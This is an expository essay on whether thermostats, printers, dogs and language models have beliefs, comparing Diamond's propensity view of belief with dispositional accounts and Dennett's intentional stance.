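# Do thermostats, dogs and language models have beliefs? The propensity view and the intentional stance

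## What it means to ascribe a belief, and four test cases

A belief ascription is a statement that someone or something has a particular belief. People often make such statements about one another, as when they say that a juror believes the witness lied. They also say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, that a dog believes its bone is under the tree, or that a chatbot believes Paris is in France. Philosophers disagree about when such statements are true.

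The propensity view, from the essay *The propositional character of belief* (2014), equates believing something with being ready to use that information in many different contexts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, by contrast, counts as a believer anything whose behaviour an observer can reliably and richly predict by treating it as a rational agent. Ordinary adults easily meet both standards, but machines, animals and language models (the neural networks behind chatbots) are harder to judge.

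### The form "S believes that p"

The standard way to ascribe a belief is "S believes that p", where S names the believer and p stands for a whole sentence, as in "Maria believes that the train is late". *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this form as one of a family. Replacing "believes" with "hopes", "doubts" or "fears" reports a different attitude of Maria's to the same proposition, which is the content of the "that" clause and can be true or false. In this usage, "believes" does not imply doubt or religious faith, and Maria need not be thinking about the train at the moment. Most of a person's beliefs are mundane and out of mind, such as the belief that one has a head.

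A proposition differs from the words that express it. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Galileo could have stated his view in Italian and still shared a present-day English speaker's belief that the earth moves, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* points out. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) concluded that someone who ascribes a belief to a dog or a device chooses the language for stating it, and need not assume that the dog or device has any sentence of that language inside it.

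Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and mistaken otherwise. An unmet desire is not false, but the person who has it wants the world to change. When it is unclear whether something has beliefs, an observer can look for a state that can be wrong about how things are.

Propositions are also rather odd. The logician Gottlob Frege placed them outside space and time, since people centuries apart can believe the same one. But a thing outside space and time presumably has no effects, while belief reports often seem to explain effects, as when we say that she ran because she believed the train was leaving. The propensity view starts from this puzzle.

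### Beliefs, desires and acts

In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, we explain why Sydney walked to the fridge by saying that she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. The general pattern is that someone who desires an outcome, and believes that an action will bring it about, will take that action, all else being equal. We can also use this pattern to predict actions. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, an acquaintance who knows both facts will expect him to stay away. Most philosophers now hold that the belief and desire cited in such an explanation cause the act, but others think they can make sense of it without causing it.

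A belief does not by itself determine what someone does. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes the umbrella will keep her dry and wants to be dry. A person who likes getting wet can hold the same belief about the weather and leave the umbrella at home. Inferring a belief from an act is even harder, because one act fits many combinations of belief and desire.

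The economist Charles Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, worked out an exact example. In the ultimatum game one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, both collect their shares; if not, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had read this as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer. Each type has one of two desires, either to maximise his own payoff or to maximise the two payoffs multiplied together, which is a strong form of fairness. Each also has one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance grows with the offer. If the sum is $100, these are the offers that maximise expected utility:

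| | Chance rises from 1/2 at $0 to certainty at $50 | Chance rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $50 | Chance rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants only his own payoff** | $25 | $50 | $50 |
| **Wants both payoffs equally** | $50 | $50 | $67 |

The selfish proposer in the right-hand column illustrates the calculation. An offer of *c* dollars leaves him 100 − *c* if the other player accepts, and he estimates the chance of acceptance at *c*/100. His expected payoff is therefore (100 − *c*) × *c*/100, which is largest when *c* is 50. Four of the six types offer half, so an observer who sees a $50 offer can rule out two types but can't tell from the offer alone which of the other four the proposer is.

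Researchers who write programs to infer mental states from behaviour meet this difficulty in explicit form. In Bayesian inverse planning, a method that *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes, the program starts from a model of how an agent with a given goal and belief would act, and then reasons backwards. In simplified form:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

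The term on the left is the probability of a goal and belief together after the observer has seen the actions. The last term is the probability the observer gave that pair beforehand. A selfish and a fair proposer who share the belief in the middle column of the table are both certain to offer $50, so P(actions | goal, belief) equals 1 for both, and the offer doesn't change the observer's odds between them. The observer could tell them apart if both proposers learned that the other player had to accept any offer. With the same desires as before, the selfish one would then offer nothing and the fair one would offer half.

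Manski's own remedy was to ask people what they expect and have them answer with a probability, which works only on subjects who can answer. People reveal their beliefs through their choices, including choices of what to say and what to assent to, but *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* points out that only creatures with language can make these verbal choices. For a dog or a small child, an observer has to infer beliefs from everything else they do. A language model can give any number of replies, but the simplest systems do nothing else that an observer could compare with those replies.

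### Truth, usefulness and what is inside

People who argue about belief in machines and animals often confuse three questions. Is the ascription true? Is it useful for predicting, explaining or repairing the thing? If it is true, what inside the thing makes it true?

People's readiness to ascribe beliefs to something is poor evidence that it has them. Viewers of animations in which simple geometric shapes move consistently report that the shapes have beliefs, desires, emotions and even morals, according to *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023). Few of these viewers would say on reflection that the shapes believe anything.

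Truth and usefulness don't always go together either. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) gives "My phone thinks we're in the car park" as an example of convenient shorthand, harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to reproach the phone. Conversely, nearly every adult passer-by believes that two and two make four, but an observer who knows this can predict almost nothing about what any of them will do in the street. McCarthy defined the two separately. He called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair it.

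The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves just as his neighbours do. It seems natural to grant that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what goes on in his head. Someone who hesitates is probably thinking of belief roughly as one thinks of a viral infection, a comparison Dennett makes in *True Believers* (1981). An outsider may guess well from the symptoms, but an internal fact decides the matter. Dennett contrasted this with a view on which asking whether a person believes something is like asking whether she has style or talent, so that the answer depends partly on the questioner's interests. He thought it a mistake to suppose that one must choose between the two.

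### Three families of theory

Representationalists hold that to believe p is to have a mental representation of p that plays a suitable part in reasoning and action. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought.

Dispositionalists say that to believe p is to have certain dispositions, or standing tendencies to behave (and, on many recent versions, to think and feel) in certain ways under certain conditions. Gilbert Ryle's example, quoted in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who holds it will say so and draw conclusions from it, but will also skate warily, shudder, and warn other skaters.

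Interpretationists hold that a creature believes p if ascribing that belief to it is part of a successful way of making sense of its behaviour as a whole.

The propensity view is a dispositional theory, and Ryle had already used the word "propensity" to describe the wary skater. It defines believing p as a tendency to take p into account, across contexts, whenever p matters to one's goals. Because the definition includes goals, it does not reduce each belief to a fixed list of movements, so the person who enjoys the rain is no counterexample. Dennett is an interpretationist. Neither the propensity view nor Dennett's account starts by specifying what a believer must have inside it, so under either one we can apply the same test to a person, a dog and a printer. A theorist in any of the three families may also be a functionalist, someone who defines belief by its typical causes and effects.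 Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland belong to none of the three families, since they deny that there are any beliefs to explain.

### A thermostat, a printer and a dog

The thermostat is the simplest case. McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the temperature is a degree above, and does nothing in between. It registers where the temperature lies relative to the setting, and it controls one switch. It doesn't detect the weather, or even whether the heat is on. If its thermometer is faulty, it will keep heating a warm room. Dennett observed that the same control mechanism, with different devices attached at either end, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

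The printer example comes from *The propositional character of belief*. The printer registers whether there is paper in the tray, and when the reading is "empty" it stops printing and turns on a light. Sometimes the light comes on while the tray is full. An owner is most inclined to say that the printer believes it is out of paper in this case, because the printer's state doesn't match the facts.

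A dog has buried a bone, someone has since taken it away, and the dog returns to the old place and tries to retrieve it. A dog registers far more than a printer does, through several senses and with a memory for places, and it can dig, run, guard, beg and whine. It is unclear how many of these activities its information about the bone affects. According to the essay, the dog behaves territorially towards the burial place only when it is hungry. This claim is based on everyday familiarity with dogs rather than an experiment.

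### A language model that someone asks about a fact

Suppose, finally, that someone asks a language model which country lies to the south of Rwanda, and it replies "Burundi". A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict text. The network is in effect a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The text is divided into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The program can repeat this step to produce anything from a sentence to a book.

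The network gets its values from training. Developers feed it passages from documents, compare its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjust the values slightly to make that token more probable. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. Whatever the network has picked up about Burundi is spread through its values, and nobody enters "Burundi is south of Rwanda" as an item in a table.

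Shanahan urged users to keep this procedure in mind. When someone gives the model "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it produces "Neil Armstrong", he says it has predicted which words are likely to follow in publicly available human text. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" by the same procedure, although there is no fact about the world to get right.

He also insisted on distinguishing the "bare-bones" model, which developers now usually call a base model, from the system they build around it. The bare model only continues text, so if a user types in a question, the most likely continuation may well not be an answer. In 2022, Shanahan described one way to get answers, which is to place hidden text before the user's words. This text introduces a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, and includes a couple of sample questions with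 correct answers. A correct answer then becomes the probable continuation of the user's question.

Besides using hidden text, developers of current assistants follow pre-training with post-training, in which they train the model further on the kind of behaviour they want from it. Recent gains in capability come increasingly from this phase, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers an international scientific review. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many different characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a person who asks an assistant about Rwanda is dealing with something like a character in a story that the network generates. The paper offers this as a model of the evidence so far, and Anthropic's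 summary, *Persona selection model*, leaves open whether post-training also gives the system goals beyond producing plausible text.

An agent has one more layer, software that carries out commands the model writes, such as a web search or a change to a file, and returns the results to the model as further input. So what "the language model" registers and can do depends on the system. A base model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a continuation. An assistant takes in a conversation and can answer the Rwanda question, translate the answer, or use it to plan a bus journey. An agent can also look up the bus and book the seat. In all three, the values set in training normally stay fixed while the system is in use. If a user corrects a mistake, later replies in that conversation can reflect the correction because it is still in the token sequence. In a new conversation the mistake may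 return, unless the surrounding software has saved a note of the correction and added it to the input.

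## The propensity view: belief as readiness to use information in many contexts

The propensity view comes from *The concept of belief and the nature of abstraction*, an essay of about a thousand words that Stephen R. Diamond posted on his blog, Juridical Coherence, in March 2014. Its first part is titled *The propositional character of belief*. Diamond, who writes legal briefs and has a doctorate in psychology, presented the theory as new. The user common_law cross-posted the essay to the discussion site LessWrong, where it received a few comments. It is little known and does not discuss Dennett. Better-known philosophers had already worked out much of the idea, and their versions fill some of the essay's gaps.

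### What the definition requires

Diamond defines believing p as a propensity to "take p into rational account" when p is relevant to one's goals. His example is his belief that his dog is in its house. If someone asks where the dog is, he will answer accordingly. If he wants the dog to come, he will shout towards the dog house, not the sofa. The belief consists in his reliable use of this one piece of information in tasks like these. When he has no interest in the dog, the belief may not affect anything he does, but he still has it because he would use the information if he needed it.

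A propensity can also fail to operate on a particular occasion. Diamond admits that he might absent-mindedly call to the dog on the sofa while knowing that it is in its house. He doesn't conclude that he briefly stopped believing it. People sometimes disregard information they believe, just as a hot-tempered person sometimes lets an insult pass. Using information also takes skills and habits, and an inhibition or a competing desire can get in the way. Diamond does not say how often someone may fail to use a piece of information and still count as believing it.

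### Why Diamond does not treat beliefs as causes

Diamond treats a belief report as a description of a state of information, which avoids the puzzle of how propositions could cause behaviour. A listener learns from the report which information a person is likely to rely on, and a listener who also knows her goals can often predict what she will do.

This argument is compatible with beliefs being causes. A body temperature of 39 degrees can make a patient shiver, although the number 39 only identifies the state of the body and has no effect itself. A proposition could identify a brain state in the same way, and that state could cause the behaviour. Diamond could accept this, since something in the brain presumably underlies the propensity.

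Curry can also accept ordinary explanations such as "she ran because she believed the train was leaving". *Beliefs as inner causes* (Curry, 2018) borrows Ned Hall's distinction between dependence and production. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without it. A producing cause is part of the mechanism that generates the effect. Curry's niece freely confesses wrongdoing to her mother, and she would not have done so unless she believed that her mother loves her unconditionally. Her confession therefore depends on the belief, but it doesn't follow that the belief is part of the mechanism that produced the confession.

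Curry asked how ordinary people think of the beliefs they ascribe. Many psychologists, citing the philosopher Donald Davidson, assume that people think of beliefs as causes that produce behaviour. Curry found no evidence for this in the research, and he pointed out that Davidson regarded beliefs as dispositions. Davidson thought the cause of behaviour was, strictly speaking, an associated event, such as noticing or remembering something. Curry has since proposed separating the "attitudes of belief" that people ascribe in everyday life from the "cognitive states of belief" that some scientists posit as parts of a mechanism. Only a theory of the cognitive states has to explain how beliefs produce behaviour. Diamond's account makes most sense as a theory of the everyday attitudes.

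### The printer, the dog and the person without paper

Diamond thinks that the concept of belief is not essential to describing the printer, since an observer can simply mention its two responses to an empty tray. (The philosopher Jonathan Bennett turned a similar thought into a rule, the unity condition, which permits belief talk only where it groups behaviours that no simpler description groups.)

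When Diamond himself runs out of paper, he may buy more, put off his work or fly into a rage, and he may do each of these in countless ways. Nobody could list them all in advance. But someone who knows that he believes he is out of paper can make a reasonable guess about what he will do in a new situation, such as when a neighbour with plenty of paper knocks on the door.

Diamond places the dog between the printer and the person, because the dog's information about the bone affects its behavior in only a few ways. He thinks only humans have full-fledged beliefs, because only they can use information in indefinitely many contexts, an ability he attributes to language.

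The essay gives no measure of this breadth, and counting actions won't provide one, since a printer with an empty tray will reject any number of different documents. Unlike the printer, a person who is out of paper uses that information for different kinds of purposes, but Diamond offers no rule for telling one purpose or context from another. An animal may use its information in a great many contexts if guarding a bone against a dog and guarding it against a child count as two, but in fewer if both count as "guarding". A LessWrong commenter on *The concept of belief and the nature of abstraction* objected that nonhuman animals do introduce information into "amazingly varied contexts". Neither he nor Diamond gave a count, and they could have agreed on every fact about dogs and still disagreed about how broadly a dog uses its information.

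### Ryle's skater and Schwitzgebel's beer

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle sorted the wary skater's tendencies into "theoretical moves" such as drawing conclusions, "executive" ones such as skating carefully, "imaginative" ones such as picturing disasters, and feelings. He called a disposition with such varied manifestations "multi-track".

Ryle counted shuddering at the thought of thin ice as part of believing that the ice is thin. Diamond's definition seems to leave this out, because shuddering serves no obvious goal. That is awkward for Diamond, who uses the rage of a person who has run out of paper as an example of what belief explains, though that rage serves no obvious goal either.

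On the other hand, including goals in the definition accounts for some exceptions. A skater might know that the ice is thin and say nothing because he would enjoy watching the others fall in. Anyone who equates the belief with a list of typical behaviours, including warning people, has to treat his silence as an exception. Diamond doesn't, because someone with that goal would use the information by keeping quiet.

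Other philosophers had already defined belief in this more unified way. As Schwitzgebel explains in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Ruth Marcus (1990) held that to believe p is to act, in the right circumstances, as if p were true. For David Hunter (2009), it is to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if p were true. Hunter's definition is so close to Diamond's that the essay can hardly claim its definition is new.

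The most detailed dispositional account is that of Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. He starts from a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with a given belief. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the cluster includes these:

- saying so when the subject comes up, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, and offering a beer to a thirsty guest (behavioural dispositions);
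- saying it silently to oneself, and feeling surprise if the fridge turns out to hold no beer (phenomenal dispositions, which concern conscious experience);
- concluding that there is something in the fridge, or that there is beer in the house (cognitive dispositions).

To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match this stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Roughly, the more of these dispositions someone has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say that she believes there is beer in the fridge.

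What counts as close enough depends on why someone is asking. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a child studying for a test has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. A teacher predicting her score on a quiz about dates can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. Someone who wonders whether she knows when Europeans arrived there should not describe the same state of mind that way.

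This partly answers the problem of breadth by replacing a count of contexts with a judgement about which dispositions matter most. Whoever ascribes the belief makes that judgement, so two observers with different purposes could describe the same dog differently without either being wrong. Schwitzgebel also wrote his account for human beings. If we extend it to machines, the phenomenal dispositions are a problem because a printer, for example, presumably doesn't feel surprise. But no single disposition is necessary, so a machine's lack of experience would weaken its match to the stereotype without settling whether it has beliefs.

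Schwitzgebel is more explicit than Diamond about failures. Dispositions show themselves only when all else is equal. If Joe is stingy and offers his guest nothing, or if speaking would set off a bomb, his silence doesn't count against his believing that he has beer. These excuses apply only in limited circumstances, and once those pass he behaves like a believer again. But if a guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none, although he understood the question and isn't lying, that failure suggests that he will depart from the stereotype in many other ways too. The case is less clear if Joe knows that the fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think that Budweiser is a beer, because he then has some of the dispositions and lacks others.

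### What information needs if it is to travel

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich suggested why some information reaches many contexts and some does not, which neither Diamond's definition nor Schwitzgebel's stereotypes explain. Speakers follow grammatical rules that they can't state, and many linguists think that a speaker's language system stores information about those rules. Suppose a woman's language system stores a certain rule, and she believes that if her language has this rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule doesn't combine with her beliefs. But if she reads in a textbook that her language has the rule, and believes it, she is likely to draw the conclusion at once. Stich called states like the stored rule "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief.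 They are largely isolated from inference, and people are not normally conscious of what they contain.

On this account, a belief can affect many kinds of conduct because it combines with a person's other beliefs. Stich's example also shows that frequent use is a poor sign of belief. The stored rule may shape thousands of the woman's sentences a day, but it does nothing else. The printer's reading is even more isolated, since the printer has no beliefs for it to combine with. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel notes that we do not believe the representations in our early visual system, and that all the major representationalist theories require a belief to be more broadly integrated than those representations are.

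The philosopher Gareth Evans anticipated Diamond's contrast between narrow and open-ended use in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), and Diamond's essay adds little to it except the examples of the printer and the dog. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food shows this only by not eating it, while a man who believes that the food is poisonous may stop a friend from eating it or serve it to an enemy. Evans held that a belief by its nature serves many projects, and that it affects each of them only through the person's other beliefs.

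Evans's better-known contribution is the generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* she has a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for any other thing *b* she can think about. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that a number is asleep.

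For example, someone who can think that the bone is under the tree and that the ball is in the kennel must also be able to think that the ball is under the tree and that the bone is in the kennel. With three objects and four hiding places, she can form twelve such thoughts. If a creature could represent only the original two arrangements, Evans would deny that it was thinking of the bone and the tree as separate things.

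The constraint limits which thoughts someone can have, while Diamond's definition concerns what someone does with the information she accepts, so a thinker can satisfy one without the other. A person may be able to form all twelve thoughts and still forget to act on the one she believes. An animal's state of alarm may affect many activities, such as feeding, moving and resting, although the animal can't take the state apart and recombine its elements. Still, recombination would help to explain how people use information in unfamiliar situations. Someone who has separate ideas of the bone, the tree and the kennel can work out what to do when the tree falls on the kennel.

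### Does the definition already assume beliefs?

Taking rain into "rational account" presumably means doing what makes sense given the rain and everything else one believes. If so, Diamond's definition of belief relies on the concept of belief. Roderick Chisholm raised this problem for behavioural definitions in 1957. Schwitzgebel illustrates it with Geronimo, who believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. Geronimo is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and isn't too confused about the route. A behavioural definition of this belief therefore has to mention a desire and some other beliefs, each of which also needs a definition.

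Hunter avoids the word "rational" by asking only what would achieve the person's goals if p were the case, but his test can fail when the person's other beliefs are false. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt is arriving by train, but drives off in the wrong direction because he is wrong about the road. This would not get him to her even if her train were on time, so by Hunter's test he isn't acting as someone would who believed that she was arriving. We can repair the test by asking what would succeed if p and all his other beliefs were true, but then the definition of belief mentions beliefs again.

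Schwitzgebel replies that this circularity matters only to someone who wants to replace all talk of belief with talk of something else, as Ryle's critics took him to be doing. Schwitzgebel wants only to say when a particular person believes a particular thing. He considers one belief at a time, so he can take the person's desires and other beliefs for granted. Diamond can give the same reply, since he set out to explain why belief ascriptions help us explain and predict behaviour. For example, if we already know that Geronimo is fond of his aunt and that he knows the way to the station, learning that he believes her train is due helps us predict what he will do.

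Functionalists such as David Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker have a more ambitious reply. They define all of a person's mental states together, by their typical physical causes, their effects on behaviour and their relations to one another. If this works, no single belief needs a separate definition in non-mental terms. But this approach requires an account of what usually causes a belief, and Diamond's definition covers only its effects.

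Schwitzgebel's reply works well for people, whom nearly everyone credits with many beliefs and desires. It helps less with the printer, because we have no uncontroversial printer beliefs or desires to start from. If the printer's goal is to print pages properly, then stopping when the tray is empty looks like a small case of taking information into account. If it has no goals, then nothing is relevant to its goals and it has no beliefs, however widely it uses its readings. Diamond does not say what it takes to have a goal. We can use his definition to rank a dog below a person once we agree that both have goals, but we can't use it to decide whether a printer belongs in the ranking.

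### People who don't use what they believe

People also fail to carry information from one context to another. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month. He realises that he will have to take another route, but on each of the next two days he drives towards the bridge and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He also forgets to leave home earlier, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the shop.

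Diamond could put a single wrong turn down to absent-mindedness, like his own shout at the sofa. Ben's failures are harder to dismiss, since he makes the same mistake twice and also neglects the information when he plans his time and his errands. Philosophers have interpreted such cases in several ways:

| Interpretation | What it implies about Ben |
|---|---|
| Belief governs considered responses (Aaron Zimmerman, Tamar Gendler) | He believes the bridge is closed, and habit steers the car. |
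| Belief shows in spontaneous conduct (Hunter) | He believes the bridge is open, whatever he would say. |
| Belief shifts with the situation (Darrell Rowbottom) | He believes it is closed when he reads the email, and loses that confidence on the road. |
| The case is in between (Schwitzgebel) | It is not quite right to say that he believes it is closed, or that he doesn't. |

Schwitzgebel himself extended the first three views to Ben, since none of those philosophers had discussed exactly this case.

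Zimmerman pointed out that it would be odd to call someone like Ben ignorant or to try to convince him with arguments, which supports the first interpretation. But Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can separate considered responses from habits so cleanly. When he starts parking in a new place, the direction he automatically walks when leaving the office may change at once, without further thought, so automatic behaviour can respond to evidence too. Rowbottom's interpretation has trouble explaining what Ben believes when he is asleep or busy with something else. People still have beliefs at such times, and it is unclear which of the two Ben would have.

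On Schwitzgebel's view, once we have described all of Ben's dispositions, there is no further fact about what he really believes. A single level of confidence, such as 60 per cent, would not capture his state either, because he is certain that the bridge is closed when he reads the email but gives it no thought when he gets into the car. He might even make the correct turn if the car in front did, and otherwise drive straight on towards the bridge.

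The propensity view doesn't settle whether Ben believes that the bridge is closed, because Diamond's essay is ambiguous about what belief requires. Diamond describes belief as the reliable use of information, but he also writes of a human "capacity" to carry information into new contexts, and he adds that language permits this without compelling it. If the capacity is enough, Ben does believe it, because he could use the information when planning his errands, even though he doesn't. Anyone who relied on that belief to predict his route would then be misled. If belief requires a tendency to use the information, attributing beliefs is more useful for prediction, but Ben only partly meets the requirement. The word "propensity" and Diamond's interest in forecasting both favour requiring a tendency.

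On that reading, people have narrow and partial beliefs as well as full-fledged ones. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a driver who knows exactly when and how far to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but can't put this into words. Her information serves one task, much as the dog's may. He also describes gradually forgetting his old telephone number in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily, later he needed a prompt, and he expected that eventually he would only be able to pick it out from a set of alternatives. So the range of contexts in which a person can use information varies from one piece of information to another, and over time. A comparison between humans and dogs therefore shouldn't set a person's best case against a dog's typical one.

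Ben would correct himself if someone reminded him, but reminders do little for Daniel, the main example in Schwitzgebel's *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017). Daniel, a graduate student, sincerely says that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals. He votes accordingly and tips generously. But he defers to doctors and lawyers without thinking, and when he tries to be respectful to a busser in a diner, he comes across as condescending. He knows or suspects all this about himself, but most of it persists.

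Philosophers whom Schwitzgebel calls intellectualists hold that sincere endorsement is enough, or nearly enough, for belief, so Daniel believes what he says. Diamond's definition conflicts with this view because it requires much more than saying the right words, and he denies that people always believe what they claim to believe. Schwitzgebel also rejects intellectualism, but in this paper his reasons are practical. He thinks the facts about Daniel allow more than one classification, and he prefers the one that draws attention to how people live. Daniel's statements reliably predict which side he will take in an argument with his right-leaning uncle, but they are a poor guide to whom he will step aside for in a hallway.

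## The intentional stance: belief as what makes a system predictable

Diamond wanted to explain why belief ascriptions help us predict what people will do, whereas Dennett made successful prediction the test of whether something has beliefs at all. Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), a paper about a chess-playing computer, and gave it its best-known form ten years later in *True Believers*.

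### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett described three stances that a person playing chess against a computer could take to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, she would predict the machine's reply by examining its circuits and using the laws of physics to trace the effects of her move through them. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when it has broken down. For example, they need little physics to predict that a flooded machine won't work.

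From the design stance, she would ignore the materials and rely on how the computer is supposed to work. If she had a copy of the program, she could follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move, provided the machine didn't malfunction. People take this stance towards an alarm clock when they look at the dial to see when it will ring, and they don't need to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett pointed out that this works only for behaviour the clock was designed to have. Predicting what the clock will do when it is full of liquid helium requires going back to physics.

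From the intentional stance, she would treat the computer as a rational opponent. She would work out the best move, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make it. If that information includes a record of her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, the best move may be one that tempts her into an exchange.

This stance carries an extra risk because it assumes that the program is good at chess. A flaw in the program can spoil the prediction even when the machine is running perfectly. But Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human player's best hope of winning was to treat the program as an intelligent opponent. The same person could still take the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the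 machine.

### How to attribute beliefs and desires

In *True Believers*, Dennett set out the intentional strategy as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that it will do it.

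"Ought" has no moral meaning here. It refers to what a well-designed creature or machine would believe, want and do in that position.

Dennett's working rule is to attribute to a thing, as beliefs, all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. If a man was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun, hardly anyone will accept that he didn't know it was loaded. But nobody expects him to know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in the room, because he had no reason to care, even though he could easily have counted them. The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things, even important ones.

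The rule also leaves out false beliefs, and Dennett thought that each of these needs a special explanation. One false belief can result from many true ones. Suppose a man in a bar falsely believes that there is a snake on the next stool. He believes this because he believes, truly, that he seems to see a snake there, that he is in a bar, and that the stool is less than a yard away. Or someone believes a falsehood because he heard it from Jones, and he correctly believes that Jones is clever and didn't mean to deceive him.

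Dennett concluded that believers mostly believe truths. He suggested that less than a tenth of a person's beliefs would fall outside his rule, though he doubted that anyone could really count beliefs. The Greek philosopher Democritus may have been wrong about everything in physics, but he also had countless ordinary beliefs, such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals. (Dennett classed sophisticated theories of the first kind as "opinions", which depend on language.)

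The observer first attributes desires that need no further reason, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. She then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is the best means to these ends. Strange or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, just as false beliefs do. Very specific desires usually need language. It is hard to see how anyone could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to a person who had not asked for them.

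These rules give Dennett an answer to the problem of circularity in behavioural definitions of belief. He accepted that an observer can infer a belief from a single act only if she already knows something about the agent's desires, and can infer a desire only if she already knows something about the agent's beliefs. He thought she could escape this circle because people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. The rules also provide a way to assign goals to an animal or a printer, which Diamond's definition lacks. The observer can start from what an animal needs to survive and reproduce, or from the purpose a machine serves.

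Finally, the observer has to decide how rational to assume the agent is. Dennett advised starting from perfect rationality and lowering the estimate where the evidence requires it. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradiction. In practice, the only implications that matter at any time are the few that bear on what the agent is about to do.

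### A mouse, a cat and some cheese

Dennett imagined a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. He used the example to show how readily everyone makes intentional predictions about animals, even people who dislike talk of animal minds.

The observer assumes that the mouse is rational. It can see the cat and the cheese, and both matter to it, so she attributes to it the beliefs that there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right. Because mice need to eat and avoid danger, she also attributes to it the desires to get the cheese and avoid the cat. Finally, she has to credit it with a simple inference: if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left; there is a cat on the left; so it had better not go left. She predicts that it will go right.

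She doesn't need to have watched this mouse before or to know anything about maze experiments. She also doesn't need to decide whether the mouse has a general belief about cats or just a habit of inferring "don't go left" from "cat on the left", because, as Dennett pointed out, the prediction is the same either way.

Now suppose the cat is stuffed and the observer knows this. She should still predict that the mouse will go right, because a stuffed cat presumably looks like a live one from where the mouse stands. She now attributes a false belief to the mouse, and can explain how the mouse came to have it.

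The prediction is about what the mouse will achieve and doesn't specify which muscles it will use. Dennett showed why this matters with another imaginary mouse, which has learned in a laboratory box to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. An experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, so that four steps no longer reach it. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of bodily movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Anyone who thinks that the mouse wants food, and that it believes pressing the bar will bring some, will expect a fifth step. Dennett was relying on what his readers would expect and did not report an experiment.

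Intentional predictions are often less exact than these. In a typical chess position a player has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. An observer who takes the intentional stance may not be able to predict which move she will choose, but can rule out most of the others. Similarly, Dennett said, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but an observer may be very confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today.

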